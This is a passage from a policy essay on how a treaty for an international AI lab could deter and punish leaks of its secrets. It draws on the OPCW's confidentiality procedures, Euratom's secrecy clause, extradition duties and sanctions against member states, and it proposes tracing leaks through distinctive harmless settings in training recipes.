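Disclosure cases at an AI lab could be harder to prosecute than the Soviet cases. Handing over American naval documents was plainly not UN business, but an AI engineer's job may include explaining methods to scientists from member states. An engineer accused of telling them too much could claim immunity for an official act. The secrets in the Soviet cases belonged to the United States and were protected by American law, but a host country's secrecy laws might not cover information that belongs to an international lab.

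### How the OPCW deals with a leak

OPCW inspectors see chemical companies' industrial secrets, so the organisation's members have written a detailed procedure for handling leaks. Under the latest revision of its confidentiality policy (OPCW, 2017), any unauthorised disclosure is a breach, whatever the motive. Carelessness that creates a clear risk of disclosure also breaks the rules, even if nothing leaks.

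If a member alleges a breach, the OPCW's Director-General must investigate. Once there is a plausible case against a serving employee, the Director-General can cut off the person's access, stop their pay or suspend them. An investigation that lasts more than three months requires a progress report, and if no breach is found, the report must state explicitly that the accused is cleared. The Director-General can reprimand former employees in writing, bar them from future jobs and take away entitlements such as money in the provident fund, a savings scheme for staff.

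The OPCW needs a state to impose any harsher penalty. The Director-General may waive immunity only if a serious breach has caused damage and a particular person is responsible, and that person may be able to appeal. Member states must then take legal action "to the extent possible", which leaves a reluctant government plenty of room to avoid acting. If the person lives in a country outside the convention, the Director-General can only ask the members for permission to encourage that country to act.

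A member state may also leak information, since the OPCW shares confidential material with its members. The Director-General can ask such a state how it handled the information, and can propose immediate protective measures to the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states. A member dissatisfied with an investigation can take its case to the Confidentiality Commission, a panel of up to 20 government nominees who serve in a personal capacity. The commission also hears disputes over breaches that involve both a member and the OPCW. According to the OPCW, it can take a dispute between two members only if both choose it or the conference of all the members refers the matter.

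It is also unclear who would pay for the damage. The OPCW Preparatory Commission, which drafted the rules, listed compensation for losses as a question to discuss, but under the convention the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff. If an inspector disclosed a company's process, the company might be able to claim only from the inspector.

The OPCW (2016) reported that, as of May 2016, nobody had called on its Confidentiality Commission in the 19 years it had existed. In May 2024 the Commission was still practising on mock disputes. Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, described it as ready to act "if called upon", and there is no public sign that it has heard a real case. The OPCW may have had very few leaks, or its members may prefer to settle them quietly.

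The best-known attempt by a member state to obtain the OPCW's secrets came from outside its staff. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car next to the headquarters. They had diplomatic passports, so the Netherlands expelled them. Russia stayed on the Executive Council and did not lose a re-election vote until November 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

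### What a treaty for an AI lab should add

The founding treaty should make disclosing the lab's secrets a crime under every member's law, including for former staff. Under the 1957 treaty that created Euratom, the European atomic energy community, each member must treat a leak of Euratom's secrets as a breach of its own secrecy laws. It must also prosecute anyone within its jurisdiction who commits such a breach if the European Commission or another member concerned asks it to. With this wording, members don't have to agree on a common secrecy law first.

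The AI lab would still have to define what counts as a secret. It could list unreleased weights, code, data recipes and settings, each with a date on which protection ends. The offence would not cover the tacit knowledge that a returning engineer brings home, such as how to judge a failing training run, because a court could hardly convict someone for having a skill.

Suspects may also move to a member state that is reluctant to act. Treaties against hijacking and torture require the state where a suspect is found to prosecute or extradite them, and an AI lab's treaty could do the same. It should also stop members from refusing extradition on the ground that the offence is political, as governments often do in espionage cases. But enforcing this duty can take far longer than an AI training method keeps its value. Belgium asked Senegal in 2005 to extradite Hissène Habré, the former president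 of Chad, on charges that included torture. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that Senegal had to prosecute him if it did not extradite him, and a special court in Dakar convicted him in 2016.

Even a duty to prosecute promptly would fail if the suspect's own government had ordered the leak, because that government could open an investigation and find nothing. So the treaty also needs a penalty for a state that benefits from a leak. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. The suspension came four years after the first of those attacks and needed a two-thirds majority. Under Forethought's voting rules, the United States could block a suspension by itself unless the treaty took away the accused member's vote.

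A lab could have a small independent panel hear the evidence, with nobody from the accusing or accused state on it. While the panel deliberated, the accused state would receive no new training methods. If the panel found against it, the state would lose access to the secret compartments for a fixed period and forfeit the deposit that each member pays on joining. The deposit would matter most for a member that was ready to leave and train models on its own, because losing access would not deter it much.

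The panel would also have to distinguish a leak from independent rediscovery. DeepSeek released a reasoning model about four months after OpenAI did, so a member's programme could plausibly match one of the lab's methods without help from the lab's staff. The lab could make copying easier to prove by putting a different unusual but harmless setting in each team's version of a recipe. If one of those settings turned up in a member's own code, the panel would know which team to ask.
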